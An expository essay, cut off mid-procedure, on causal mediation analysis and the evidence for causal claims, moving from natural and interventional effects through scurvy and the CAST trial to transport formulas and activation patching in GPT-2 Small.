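James Robins and Sander Greenland defined the main quantities in 1992. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave them the names most people now use. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches as a side effect. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works.

Write M(1) for the aspirin a patient would take if she got the drug, and M(0) for what she would take without it. Y(1, m) is her outcome with the drug and a fixed amount of aspirin, m. The unusual quantity is Y(1, M(0)), her outcome if she got the drug but took only as much aspirin as she would have taken without it. Three averages over all the patients are then:

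- Controlled direct effect: Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)
- Natural direct effect: Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))
- Natural indirect effect: Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

The two natural effects sum to the total effect of the drug, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), because Y(1, M(0)) cancels.

A doctor deciding whether to put every patient on aspirin needs the drug's controlled direct effect. The manufacturer may instead want to know whether the drug would still work if chemists stopped it from causing headaches. Patients would still take aspirin for their other headaches, so the manufacturer needs the natural direct effect.

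There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding a variable fixed can't block the direct route. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect doesn't isolate an indirect effect either. Suppose the drug works if and only if the patient takes aspirin, and half the patients take aspirin whether or not they get the drug. The total effect is 0.5 and the controlled direct effect without aspirin is 0. The difference is 0.5, but the indirect effect through aspirin is 0 because the drug doesn't change anyone's aspirin use.

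Even the natural effects can divide the total effect in two ways. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only if she gets the drug, and recovers only with both. By the definitions above, her direct effect is 0 and her indirect effect is 1. But if we measure the direct effect with her aspirin use fixed at what it would be with the drug, as Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)), it is 1, which leaves 0 for the indirect effect. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, note that the two divisions generally differ unless the drug adds the same amount with aspirin as without it. When two treatments work only in combination, there may be no single right answer to how much of the effect went through one of them.

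### The assumption that links two worlds

Here are invented results from a large trial that randomised the drug and left patients to decide about aspirin.

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who take aspirin | 20% | 60% |
| Recovery among those who don't take aspirin | 30% | 50% |
| Recovery among those who do | 40% | 80% |
| Recovery overall | 32% | 68% |

The total effect is 36 percentage points. To divide it, we need the average of Y(1, M(0)), which nobody has observed. Pearl's solution, now called the mediation formula, combines the recovery rates of people on the drug with the aspirin habits of people off it:

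0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%

The natural direct effect is therefore 56 − 32 = 24 points, and the natural indirect effect is 68 − 56 = 12 points.

This calculation needs several assumptions. One is that nothing distorts the comparison between people with and without the drug, which randomising the drug ensures. Another is that, among people who got the same treatment, those who took aspirin are comparable to those who didn't, at least after adjusting for recorded differences. Researchers could ensure this by randomising aspirin too. But as Miles (2022) points out in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, the drug would then no longer influence who takes aspirin, and that influence is half of what they want to study.

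The most controversial assumption is cross-world independence. It requires that how a patient would do on the drug, with a given amount of aspirin, is unrelated to how much aspirin she would take off the drug:

Y(1, m) is independent of M(0)

To check this assumption, researchers would have to know M(0) and Y(1, m) for the same patient. But they can see M(0) only in someone who doesn't get the drug and Y(1, m) only in someone who does. Randomising the drug, the aspirin or both doesn't solve this, because each patient still either gets the drug or doesn't. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) concludes that researchers can neither enforce the assumption by randomisation nor falsify it. The assumption follows if the error terms in Pearl's structural equations are independent, but Richardson and Robins reject that premise for the same reason.

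The estimate of the indirect effect depends heavily on the cross-world assumption. The 20% who take aspirin without the drug might have chronic headaches, and the drug might work differently for them. If we drop the assumption and keep the others, the average of Y(1, M(0)) could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. It would be 70% if all of these patients would recover on the drug with aspirin, and everyone who would recover on the drug without aspirin were among the other 80%. The trial results are therefore compatible with an indirect effect anywhere from −2 to 38 points. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025) show in *Bounds for causal mediation effects* that an established formula for such ranges uses the same reasoning and sometimes gives a wider range than necessary.

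The assumption fails when the treatment affects something that influences both the mediator and the outcome. For example, Miles wanted to know whether one of two drug combinations taken by HIV patients in Nigeria failed more often because patients skipped more pills. But a drug's toxicity may lead patients to skip pills and may also affect the infection in other ways. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) describes a practical case where the assumption can fail even without such a variable.

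### Multiplying two averages

Researchers sometimes try to avoid these difficulties by running two experiments. One shows that the treatment changes the mediator, and the other shows that the mediator changes the outcome. Imai and colleagues call this the "causal chain" approach, and warn that both average effects can be positive while the indirect effect is negative.

Suppose coaching leads 40% of pupils to do an extra hour of homework. These pupils already study late, so the extra hour tires them and lowers their scores by one mark. Coaching doesn't change how much homework the other 60% do, although an extra hour would raise their scores by one mark.

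| | Share of pupils | Effect of coaching on homework | Effect of an extra hour on marks | Effect of coaching through homework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already study late | 40% | +1 hour | −1 | −1 |
| Others | 60% | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | | +0.4 hours | +0.2 | −0.4 |

Coaching lowers marks by an average of 0.4 through homework, because the only pupils it leads to do more homework are those whom extra homework harms. A researcher who multiplied the average effects would conclude that it raises marks by 0.08, since coaching adds an average of 0.4 hours of homework and an extra hour raises marks by an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The product would have the wrong sign even if each experiment included every pupil in the country and measured its average exactly.

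Multiplying the average effects of two links in a causal chain gives the average effect through the chain only if the sizes of the two effects are uncorrelated across units. This is a strong assumption, because people's reasons for responding to a cause often also influence what their response leads to.

### Replacing the mediator with a lottery

Interventional indirect effects are defined differently, so they don't require the cross-world assumption about Y(1, m) and M(0) in the same patient. Everyone gets the drug, and a lottery decides who takes aspirin. The lottery gives aspirin to 60% of one group, the share who would take it with the drug, and to 20% of the other, the share who would take it without the drug. The interventional indirect effect is the difference in recovery between the groups, which is again 12 points with the figures above. If researchers have recorded characteristics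 such as age, they hold a separate lottery for each kind of patient.

Miles objects that the interventional indirect effect needn't measure mediation. He proposes that any measure of an indirect effect should be zero when the treatment doesn't change any unit's outcome by changing its mediator. The natural indirect effect is always zero in that case, but the interventional one may not be.

Suppose a school sends parents reminders about the parasite medicine. Half the children take the tablets only if their parents get a reminder, but these children are healthy and have no parasite. The other half have the parasite, and the tablets would cure them, but their parents refuse the tablets with or without a reminder.

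| | Half without the parasite | Half with the parasite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of reminder on taking tablets | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Effect of tablets on health | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effect of reminder on health | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reminders don't improve any child's health, by any route. But half the children take tablets with reminders and none do without them, so the interventional effect compares giving tablets to a random half of the children with giving them to none. Half of the children randomly given tablets have the parasite and recover, so the share of healthy children rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This increase is the estimated "indirect effect" of reminders.

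The figure is correct as a prediction about handing out tablets at random, which a health ministry might want, but wrong as an account of how reminders work. The total effect of the reminders is zero, which would at least give researchers reason to suspect a problem. As Miles notes, interventional direct and indirect effects don't generally add up to the ordinary total effect.

If the school had tested every child for the parasite beforehand, researchers could have held a separate lottery in each half and found the correct answer, zero. They couldn't do this in the example Miles uses for his proof, because the variable that separates the two groups may itself depend on the treatment. He tried two ways of accounting for such a variable in the lottery, and neither solved the problem. The false effect in his example can be arbitrarily close to 1/4 or −1/4.

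Tyler VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen, who have both worked on interventional effects, argued that such a mismatch would arise only in "extremely unusual settings", where the treatment changes the mediator in one set of people and the mediator affects the outcome only in another. Miles replies that ruling this out requires an extra assumption, and that some overlap between the two sets doesn't guarantee the right direction. The coaching example supports him. Both links are present in 40% of pupils and no pupil benefits from coaching through homework, yet the interventional indirect effect would be +0.08.

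In the data from Nigeria, the estimated indirect effect was 0.14 percentage points and was not statistically significant. Miles argues that, without stronger assumptions, even if this were known to be the true interventional effect, it would not be evidence that skipped pills explained the difference between the drugs for any patient.

### Experiments designed to study a mediator

Imai and colleagues compare five designs. All except the single-experiment design require researchers to change the mediator in a way that affects the outcome only through the mediator.

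| Design | What researchers do | What they can learn about the average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Single experiment | Randomise the treatment only | A range that always includes zero, if mediator and outcome are yes-or-no |
| Parallel | Add a second group in which they randomise both treatment and mediator | A range that sometimes reveals the sign, or a single value if treatment and mediator don't interact in any unit |
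| Crossover | Give each unit both treatments in turn, and the second time hold the mediator at its first value | A single value, if the first treatment has no lasting influence |
| Parallel encouragement | As in the parallel design, but only nudge the mediator | A range, for all units or for those who respond to the nudge |
| Crossover encouragement | As in the crossover design, but only nudge the mediator | A single value for units whose mediator follows the nudge |

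The parallel design gives the correct indirect effect in both worked examples, because researchers subtract effects instead of multiplying them. Suppose coaching also adds two marks directly. An ordinary trial would show a total effect of 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 marks, and a trial that fixed everyone's homework would show an effect of 2. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.4, the true indirect effect. For the reminders, both trials would show an effect of 0, so the difference would also be 0.

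The subtraction works here because coaching doesn't change the effect of an extra hour of homework on any pupil. Researchers can test whether such interactions are zero on average, but not whether they are zero for every unit. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which the indirect effect is 1 for every unit, but the interactions in one half of the population cancel those in the other. The test of the average therefore detects no interaction, and the subtraction gives an indirect effect of 0.

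Without the no-interaction assumption, researchers can only estimate a range for the indirect effect. Imai and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which some people read a negative news story about immigration with a picture of a Latino man. These readers were more anxious than the others and more opposed to immigration. The researchers then simulated a population that could have produced these results, in which the true indirect effect through anxiety was 0.301. The range would be −0.175 to 0.825 with the single experiment and 0.090 to 0.693 with the parallel design. Researchers can't set a person's anxiety directly, but they can nudge it by asking people to write about a frightening event in their lives. The range would then be 0.026 to 0.718, which is still entirely positive.

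In the crossover design, researchers actually observe Y(1, M(0)). They record how much aspirin a patient takes without the drug, then give her the drug and keep her aspirin at that level. The design requires something like Holland's temporal stability, so it won't work for a disease that the first treatment cures.

The design suits job applications better. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers invented résumés with typically white or typically black names. They measured a controlled direct effect, because they had chosen the qualifications themselves. Imai and colleagues suggest using the real résumés of black applicants, sending some unchanged and some with a white-sounding name, which would keep qualifications at their actual values. Researchers could send the two versions of a résumé to different employers, so that nobody sees the same one twice. The design also suits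 computer programs, and researchers have adapted mediation methods to neural networks.

### Splitting the treatment

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, propose changing the treatment and leaving the mediator alone. Suppose one component of Pearl's drug attacks the disease and another causes the headaches. Researchers could then run a trial with four groups, in which patients get both components, neither, or either one alone. Patients who got only the component that attacks the disease would take as much aspirin as they would without the drug, so their outcomes would be Y(1, M(0)). The resulting quantities, called separable effects, involve no cross-world assumption. But researchers have to find the components first, and it is hard to see how a school would separate the part of coaching that changes homework from the part that doesn't.

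Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*, apply Miles's test to this proposal. A four-group trial could confirm that the headache-free component leaves aspirin use unchanged on average, but not that it does so for each patient, since it might lead some to take more and others less. Chen and Lin prove that if the separation holds only on average, the separable indirect effect can be nonzero even when nothing is mediated in anyone. If it holds for every individual, the separable effect equals the natural one and passes the test, but this stronger assumption is again untestable. They conclude that researchers face a trade-off between an effect that truly measures mediation and assumptions that an experiment could refute. *Evaluating causal indirect effects when mediators are left-censored* (2026) describes the natural effects as still in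 widespread use despite the objections.

Dividing a treatment into hypothetical components doesn't provide more information from a completed trial. Breum and colleagues show that when unrecorded factors influence both the mediator and the outcome, the data are compatible with exactly the same range of values for the separable effects as for the natural effects. They apply this result to a trial to examine whether eating peanuts in infancy affects peanut allergy through changes in the immune system. Unlike the natural effects, the separable effects could be measured in a future trial if researchers learned how to give the components separately.

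Nabi and Benkeser (2026) look for cases where researchers can work out M(0) without observing it. One of their examples is a programme that chlorinates a community's water. The mediator is whether a household's tap water contains faecal bacteria, and the outcome is stomach illness. For a chlorinated household, M(0) is whether the water would have contained the bacteria without the chlorine, which nobody can observe. But suppose that untreated tap water contains the bacteria if and only if there is a source of contamination upstream. An inspector who finds such a source then knows M(0) for every household downstream, chlorinated or not.

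Y(1, M(0)) then becomes an average over two ordinary groups: households with an upstream source, if they had chlorination but contaminated taps, and households without one, if they had chlorination and clean taps. Researchers could in principle estimate both, and they could refute the supposition by finding an unchlorinated household with an upstream source and a clean tap. Nabi and Benkeser don't claim that such conditions are common. Where the conditions hold, researchers can estimate the indirect effect because they already know how bacteria reach the tap, which is part of the mechanism they set out to study.

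## When each kind of knowledge has failed on its own

People often have to choose a treatment when they know its effect but not its mechanism, or when they have an idea of its mechanism but haven't measured its effect. Two episodes from medicine show how the choice can go wrong in each situation.

### Lemons, limes and scurvy

Scurvy rots the gums, weakens the knees and can kill. In May 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, chose twelve sailors with the disease and gave them the same basic diet. He then gave each pair of men a different treatment: cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a paste of garlic and mustard seed, or oranges and lemons. The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the two men who had eaten it was fit for duty, and the other was soon well enough to nurse the rest.

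The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to its sailors in 1795. According to Chick, in *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin*, the naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and two between 1806 and 1810.

Around 1860 the Admiralty replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. The BBC's *James Lind* (2016) traces the change to Lind's suggestion that lemons worked because they were acidic, since limes were acidic too, and cheaper. Chick emphasises that people called both juices "lime juice". The two accounts are compatible, because the shared name would have done less harm if people had known how the juices differed. Lind's own trial was evidence against the acid theory, since four of his twelve patients took vinegar or sulphuric acid and neither cured them.

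In 1875 an expedition left England for the North Pole with plenty of lime juice, but its crews had severe scurvy by the end of the first Arctic winter. The crew of the *Investigator*, which sailed in 1850 with lemon juice, had stayed almost free of scurvy for two years. An official inquiry couldn't explain the expedition's outbreak. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) explained it by comparing the juices in animals. Fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice, and preserved lime juice was useless. One monkey developed severe scurvy on a daily ration of fresh lime juice and recovered on the same amount of lemon juice. Scurvy can take four to eight months to appear on a poor diet, so a useless juice would have seemed to work on shorter voyages.

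By 1918 many people no longer believed that citrus worked against scurvy. On an expedition to Franz Josef Land in the 1890s, a sledging party without lime juice stayed healthy on fresh bear meat, while the men on the ship, who took lime juice every day but ate canned and salted meat, got scurvy. This seemed to support a theory that tainted meat caused the disease. Captain Scott's Antarctic expeditions of 1901 and 1910 chose their provisions based on that theory, and Chick had little doubt that Scott had scurvy when he died.

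Lind had a mechanism in mind, so the navy's case was not simply one of knowing an effect and lacking a mechanism. According to Varga's *Understanding in Medicine* (2023), Lind thought that damp air blocked the pores, which stopped the body from perspiring properly, and that lemons and oranges dissolved the blockage. This theory gave him no reason to expect that heat would spoil the juice. He later treated patients with a boiled concentrate, which had lost much of its vitamin C, and never compared it with fresh fruit.

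Lind also denied that a lack of fruit and vegetables was the main cause of scurvy. Hemilä (2022), in *A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy*, quotes his argument that nobody recorded scurvy in the besieged towns that ancient armies starved for months or years. His trial didn't contradict this, since a cure need not supply what was missing. Aspirin, for example, relieves headaches that aren't caused by a lack of aspirin. In 1734 the physician Johann Bachstrom had correctly blamed a diet without fresh vegetables, but he said little about how it caused the disease. De Vreese (2008), in *Causal (mis)understanding and the search for scientific explanations*, thinks that Lind's theory gave deeper causal understanding by the standards of the time, even though it was wrong. That seems a generous use of "understanding", because Lind's theory answered more questions than Bachstrom's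 but got important ones wrong.

The way the mistake was discovered is also a problem for mechanists. Experimenters in 1918 found the difference between lemons and limes by measuring effects, without knowing what the active substance was. Albert Szent-Györgyi didn't isolate vitamin C until 1928. Someone who thinks measuring effects is enough can therefore argue that the Admiralty wrongly assumed a result for lemons applied to limes, and that it needed another trial. A mechanist can reply that nobody saw any reason to run one. If the Admiralty had known that the juice contained a fragile substance, it would probably have tested every new fruit and preservation method.

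### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra, premature heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats. They reasoned that the beats could trigger a fatal heart rhythm, so suppressing them should save lives. Many doctors in the 1980s were optimistic about this approach, according to *Preventing Sudden Death And The Use Of Prophylactic Implanted Defibrillators*.

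The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested the idea with three drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. The researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients to see whether they worked on the heartbeat. They did in 1,727 patients, or 75%, and only these patients went on to the main trial, where a random draw gave each of them either a drug that had worked or a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) announced that the researchers had stopped the encainide and flecainide arms because too many patients were dying. These are the final figures for those two drugs, after an average of ten months:

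| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

Of the patients on the drugs, 8.3% died, compared with 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The groups had similar rates of non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure, so a doctor watching her own patients would have had little warning. The researchers continued to study moricizine in a second trial, but stopped that early too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who didn't take it.

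The doctors were right about the first step in their mechanism, because the drugs did suppress the beats. The second step rested mainly on a correlation between the beats and sudden death. The beats might be a harmless sign of a damaged heart. Or suppressing them might save some people, while the drugs kill a larger number in some other way. The trial shows only the total effect, so it doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

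Mechanists can fairly say that the doctors had only a sketch of the mechanism, and that a complete account would have included whatever made the drugs dangerous. But a sketch with an important part missing can look complete to the people using it. Counting deaths was the only way to find out how many patients the drugs would kill.

### The Russo–Williamson thesis

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that medicine needs both kinds of knowledge to establish a cause. In *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine* (2019), Williamson argues that to establish a causal claim, one normally has to establish both that the supposed cause and effect are suitably correlated and that some mechanism can account for the correlation. He counts a claim as established when it is secure enough to serve as evidence for further claims.

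The thesis is sensible when applied to CAST. Before the trial, doctors had a plausible mechanism but no good evidence that patients who took the drugs lived longer, so they had not established that the drugs saved lives. Evidence about mechanisms can also expose a false correlation. In Varga's example, researchers found that people who spent a lot of time on mobile phone calls were more likely to have certain cancers. Nobody could find a likely way for the phones to cause these cancers, which helped persuade researchers that the correlation came from error or chance.

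Treatments that doctors accepted before anyone knew how they worked are harder for the thesis to account for. The navy issued lemon juice more than a century before the discovery of vitamin C. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane showed only in 1971 that it relieves pain by blocking the production of prostaglandins. Doctors concluded from CAST in 1989 that encainide and flecainide were killing patients like those in the trial, and two years later the researchers still didn't know how. Doctors had good reason to stop giving such patients the drugs without waiting to learn the mechanism.

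Defenders reply that the thesis requires evidence that *some* mechanism exists, not a description of it. A good trial can provide this evidence. If randomisation makes confounding unlikely and the difference is too large to be due to chance, the drug must be doing something in the body. Illari, in *Mechanistic evidence*, points out that the original thesis conflated two meanings of "evidence of mechanism". The phrase can mean evidence from a particular source, such as laboratory work on cells, or evidence from any source that a mechanism exists.

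The reply defends the thesis against the aspirin and CAST cases, but it also weakens the thesis. If one large trial can establish both the correlation and the existence of a mechanism, a researcher who has run the trial doesn't have to study what happens inside the patient. Critics such as Jeremy Howick and Alex Broadbent, whom Varga cites, could accept this version of the thesis, since they mainly object to the claim that clinical studies are never enough on their own.

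Russo and Williamson's supporters also appeal to history. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors in a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and far fewer mothers died of childbed fever. Many doctors remained unconvinced until others showed that germs cause such infections. The delay fits the thesis, because Semmelweis had established a correlation but no mechanism. But the case shows only what persuaded doctors at the time. Mothers died in the meantime, which is a reason to think the doctors were wrong to wait.

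*Taking the Russo-Williamson thesis seriously in the social sciences* extends the defence of that thesis to fields where trials are rarer. The thesis is more useful there because a correlation in government records could have many explanations, and evidence about the steps between the supposed cause and its effect can help to eliminate some of them.

As a compromise, Varga suggests that a trial may be enough to establish a cause, but that understanding a disease requires knowing its mechanism. The body needs vitamin C to make collagen, a protein in skin, gums and bone. This explains why rotten gums, spots on the skin and painful joints are all symptoms of one disease, scurvy. Lind's trial could not have provided that explanation.

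### Carrying an effect to another population

Even a well-established effect may not hold elsewhere. *Mechanisms, ceteris paribus laws and covering-law explanation* (Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten, 2018) uses a toilet as its standard example. Pressing the lever flushes it, but only because the parts inside the cistern are arranged in a certain way. Most people don't know the arrangement, but they manage because they can recognise a toilet. Cartwright and colleagues call such recognisable features "markers". On this view, the Admiralty relied on bad markers, since neither acidity nor the name "lime juice" picked out the juices that prevented scurvy.

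Statisticians use markers too, in a more exact way. Suppose a trial finds that a treatment raises the share of people who recover by 0.10 among the young and 0.30 among the old. To predict its average effect somewhere else, we weight each group's effect by that group's share of the new population:

Average effect = (0.10 × share who are young) + (0.30 × share who are old)

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
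| Share who are young | 80% | 30% |
| Share who are old | 20% | 70% |
| Contribution of the young | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Contribution of the old | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Average effect | 0.14 | 0.24 |

If the trial took place in Town A, its overall result of 0.14 would badly underestimate the treatment's effect in Town B. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim call this kind of calculation a transport formula and worked out rules for when it is valid.

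The calculation assumes that the treatment's average effect on young people is the same in both towns, and that its average effect on old people is too. In a structural model, the equation for recovery must be the same in both towns, and any other factor in it that changes the treatment's effect must be equally common in both towns among people of the same age. The trial can't test this because it included nobody from Town B.

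Suppose the treatment is the parasite medicine, which helps only children who have the parasite and no other illness. In Town A, 10% of younger children and 30% of older ones meet that condition, which is why the effects are 0.10 and 0.30. But Town B has clean water, and only 5% of its children meet the condition, whatever their age, so the true effect there is 0.05, not 0.24. Age predicted the effect in Town A because older children had spent more years drinking dirty water. Someone who knew how the medicine worked would have tested children for the parasite and other illnesses instead of relying on age.

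A single trial doesn't show what it would mean for a treatment to have "the same effect" elsewhere. Suppose a medicine reduces the share of people who fall ill from 20% to 10%, and we want to use it where 40% fall ill. If it always prevents ten cases per hundred people, 30% will still fall ill there, but if it always halves the risk, 20% will. The trial fits both predictions equally well. If we know that a parasite causes all the cases and that the medicine kills it in half of those who carry it, we have a reason to expect 20%. Without that knowledge, we could run a trial in the new place, but that would measure the effect there directly instead of predicting it from the first trial.

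Cardiologists still disagree about how widely the CAST result applies. The preliminary report said that nobody knew whether it held for other patients, but guidelines later warned against flecainide in many kinds of heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts the warning for patients like those in the trial but calls extending it to others, such as people with thickened heart muscle, a major error. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* adds that most of the trial's patients had just had a heart attack, and that only 19% had had a procedure to open a blocked artery and another 19% bypass surgery. Patients today are more likely to have had such treatment.

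How much this matters depends on how the drugs killed people. In CAST, patients on encainide or flecainide had 8.7 times the risk of those on placebo after a non-Q-wave heart attack, but only 1.7 times after a Q-wave one. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* takes this as a sign that the drugs are dangerous when the heart muscle is short of blood, rather than when it is scarred. If so, patients with scars but a good blood supply might be able to take flecainide safely. But the evidence is thin, since only 89 patients died in total and the comparison divides them into small groups. The reviewers are right that CAST didn't show harm in other patients, but it didn't show that the drug was safe for them either, and patients could die if doctors wrongly assume it is.

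### What economists want from a trial

Economists have argued about the same problem since they began running large numbers of trials in poor countries. In 2010 Angus Deaton complained that a trial may show that a project worked without showing why, so a government elsewhere can't tell whether to copy it. He wanted economists to use experiments to test general ideas about how people behave rather than to evaluate one project after another.

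The philosopher Nancy Cartwright discusses a nutrition programme that taught mothers how to feed their children. It seemed to work in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, but a similar programme in Bangladesh did little good. In many Bangladeshi families the men did the shopping and the mother-in-law controlled the food, so teaching the mother changed less. The evidence from Tamil Nadu didn't come from a randomised trial, but even a perfect trial there would have measured only the effect of teaching mothers in a place where mothers decided what children ate.

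James Heckman's complaint concerns who the effect is for. Imagine that a city sends a randomly chosen half of its unemployed residents a letter inviting them to a training course. The letter raises attendance from 10% to 50%, and those who got it later earn an average of £200 a month more than those who didn't. If the letter affects earnings only by getting people onto the course, and doesn't put anyone off, the gain comes entirely from the 40% who attended because of it:

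£200 ÷ 0.40 = £500 a month each

Economists call this a local average treatment effect. It doesn't measure the effect on the half who ignored the letter, or on the 10% who would have attended anyway. If the city made the course compulsory, the new students might gain much less than £500, perhaps because they had stayed away knowing it wouldn't help them. A different nudge, such as free bus tickets, would attract different people and could give a different figure. Heckman argued that economists should start with the policy question and model why people choose to attend, so that they can predict what other policies would do.

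Guido Imbens replied to both in *Better LATE than Nothing* (2010), where LATE stands for local average treatment effect. He agreed that the people who respond to a letter are seldom exactly the people a government cares about. But the £500 estimate depends on a few assumptions that others can examine, whereas an estimate for the whole city also depends on guesses about people whose response nobody has observed. He recommended reporting the local effect separately from any extrapolation, so that readers who reject the extrapolation can still use the local effect, and Heckman can still add a model afterwards.

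A 1986 study by Robert LaLonde gives some support to Imbens's caution. Researchers had evaluated a training programme with a randomised trial, and LaLonde tried to reproduce the trial's result using the statistical models economists would have used without one. The models gave widely varying estimates, many of them far from the trial's, and the usual checks didn't reliably show which to trust. Those models were simpler than the ones Heckman favours, and he later argued that better data and testing would remove much of the problem. Still, an economist using them without a trial for comparison could easily have picked a wrong estimate.

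Deaton and Cartwright are right that a credible answer about one place can be a poor guide to another. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (2018), by Tessa Bold and colleagues, reports an example. Schools that hired an extra teacher on a short contract got better test scores when a charity ran the scheme, but not when the Kenyan government did, although the contracts were identical. Bold and colleagues discovered this with another randomised comparison, as Imbens might have advised. To explain it, they had to find out how the scheme worked in practice, and their evidence pointed to delays and to political opposition that changed how teachers understood the government's contracts.

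## What interventions on a learned model establish

A learned model is a program, such as a neural network, whose numerical settings (weights) come from training rather than from a programmer. As Jonas and Kording did with their simulated chip, researchers can run such a model on an input, then run it again on the same input after changing one internal number. They can then observe both potential outcomes for the same unit, whereas a doctor can observe only one for each patient.

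*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) treats a network as a set of structural equations. The input comes from outside, and each internal value, or activation, follows from earlier ones. Overwriting an activation is an intervention in the strict sense because it leaves every other equation unchanged. Researchers know all the equations exactly, can read every variable at once, and can make as many changes as they like. But the network has enormous numbers of weights and activations, and only the input and output have obvious meanings.

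### Holland's assumptions inside a network

Most of the assumptions that Holland needed for people hold automatically for an exact edit to a network's activations.

| Assumption | Does it hold for an exact edit? |
|---|---|
| Temporal stability | Yes, if nobody changes the weights between runs |
| Causal transience | Yes, because a run leaves the weights as they were |
| Unit homogeneity | Yes for two copies with the same input, but not for two different inputs |
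| No interference between units | Yes, if the runs are separate |
| One version of the treatment | Yes, if researchers specify the new numbers exactly |
| Independence of treatment and potential outcomes | Not needed, because every unit gets both treatments |
| Constant effect | Not needed for one input, and usually false across inputs |

There are a few practical exceptions. Language models often choose the next word by a random draw, so researchers compare the probabilities before the draw. Rounding can differ slightly between computers. A chatbot that saved notes from one conversation for the next would violate causal transience.

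Researchers can easily measure some quantities in a learned network that nobody can measure in patients. Dawid complained that no trial could reveal how each person's two potential outcomes are paired. In a network, researchers can record the outcome with and without an edit for every input they try, and count how many outcomes the edit made worse. They can also observe the natural direct effect, while estimating it in medicine depends on the untestable cross-world assumption.

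### Activations and concepts

Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims about language models "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". In one example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the model would have answered if its layer 5 activations had been those it has for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for such questions has three steps: infer the hidden factors behind the observed run, make the change, and recalculate with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that swapping the activations does only the second step, because researchers lack the structural model that the other two require.

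It seems that a researcher can find out how a model's output would have differed with other raw activations by swapping them and running the rest of the computation. The prompt and the weights determine the whole run, so there are no hidden factors to infer, and the program itself is the structural model.

Their argument is much stronger when the claim is about a concept. They distinguish activations from representations, which researchers obtain by applying a mathematical map to the activations in the hope of isolating something meaningful. Suppose someone claims that the model would have answered "Rome" if it had represented the tower as being in Rome. The two prompts also differ in the building's name, age and shape, and swapping all the activations in a layer may change any of these. To test the claim, a researcher must know which change to the activations would alter only the represented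 location. Different maps imply different changes, which may lead to different answers.

In Holland's terms, "representing a different city" is a treatment with many versions. McGrath and colleagues are right that we can observe the outcomes with and without an exact edit, and Joshi and colleagues are right that this doesn't establish what the edit meant. Most claims that people care about, such as that a model represents honesty, are about concepts.

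### Activation patching on a simple sentence

In activation patching, researchers replace an internal value during one run with its value from another run and measure the change in the output. A common test case is naming the indirect object of a sentence. Given "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to", a model should continue with "Mary".

Many of these experiments use GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards. For each word, the model keeps a running list of 768 numbers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a block called an MLP, which processes one word's list at a time. Both add their results to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next word.

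Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023 that GPT-2 Small does this task in stages. Certain heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to find the other name and copy it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for the position signal by patching, roughly as follows:

1. Choose a target sentence, such as the one above, and a donor sentence that differs only in beginning "John and Mary".
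2. Run the model on the donor and save the activations at one place, such as the list for the last word after layer 8.
3. Run the model on the target and record how far Mary's score is ahead of John's.
4. Run the target again, but overwrite the activations at that place with the saved ones, and let the later layers continue as usual.
5. Record Mary's lead again.

Mary is the right answer to both sentences, but John, the repeated name, comes second in the target's opening and first in the donor's. If the saved numbers carry the position of the repeated name, the patched run should treat Mary, the first name in the target, as the repeated name and output "John".

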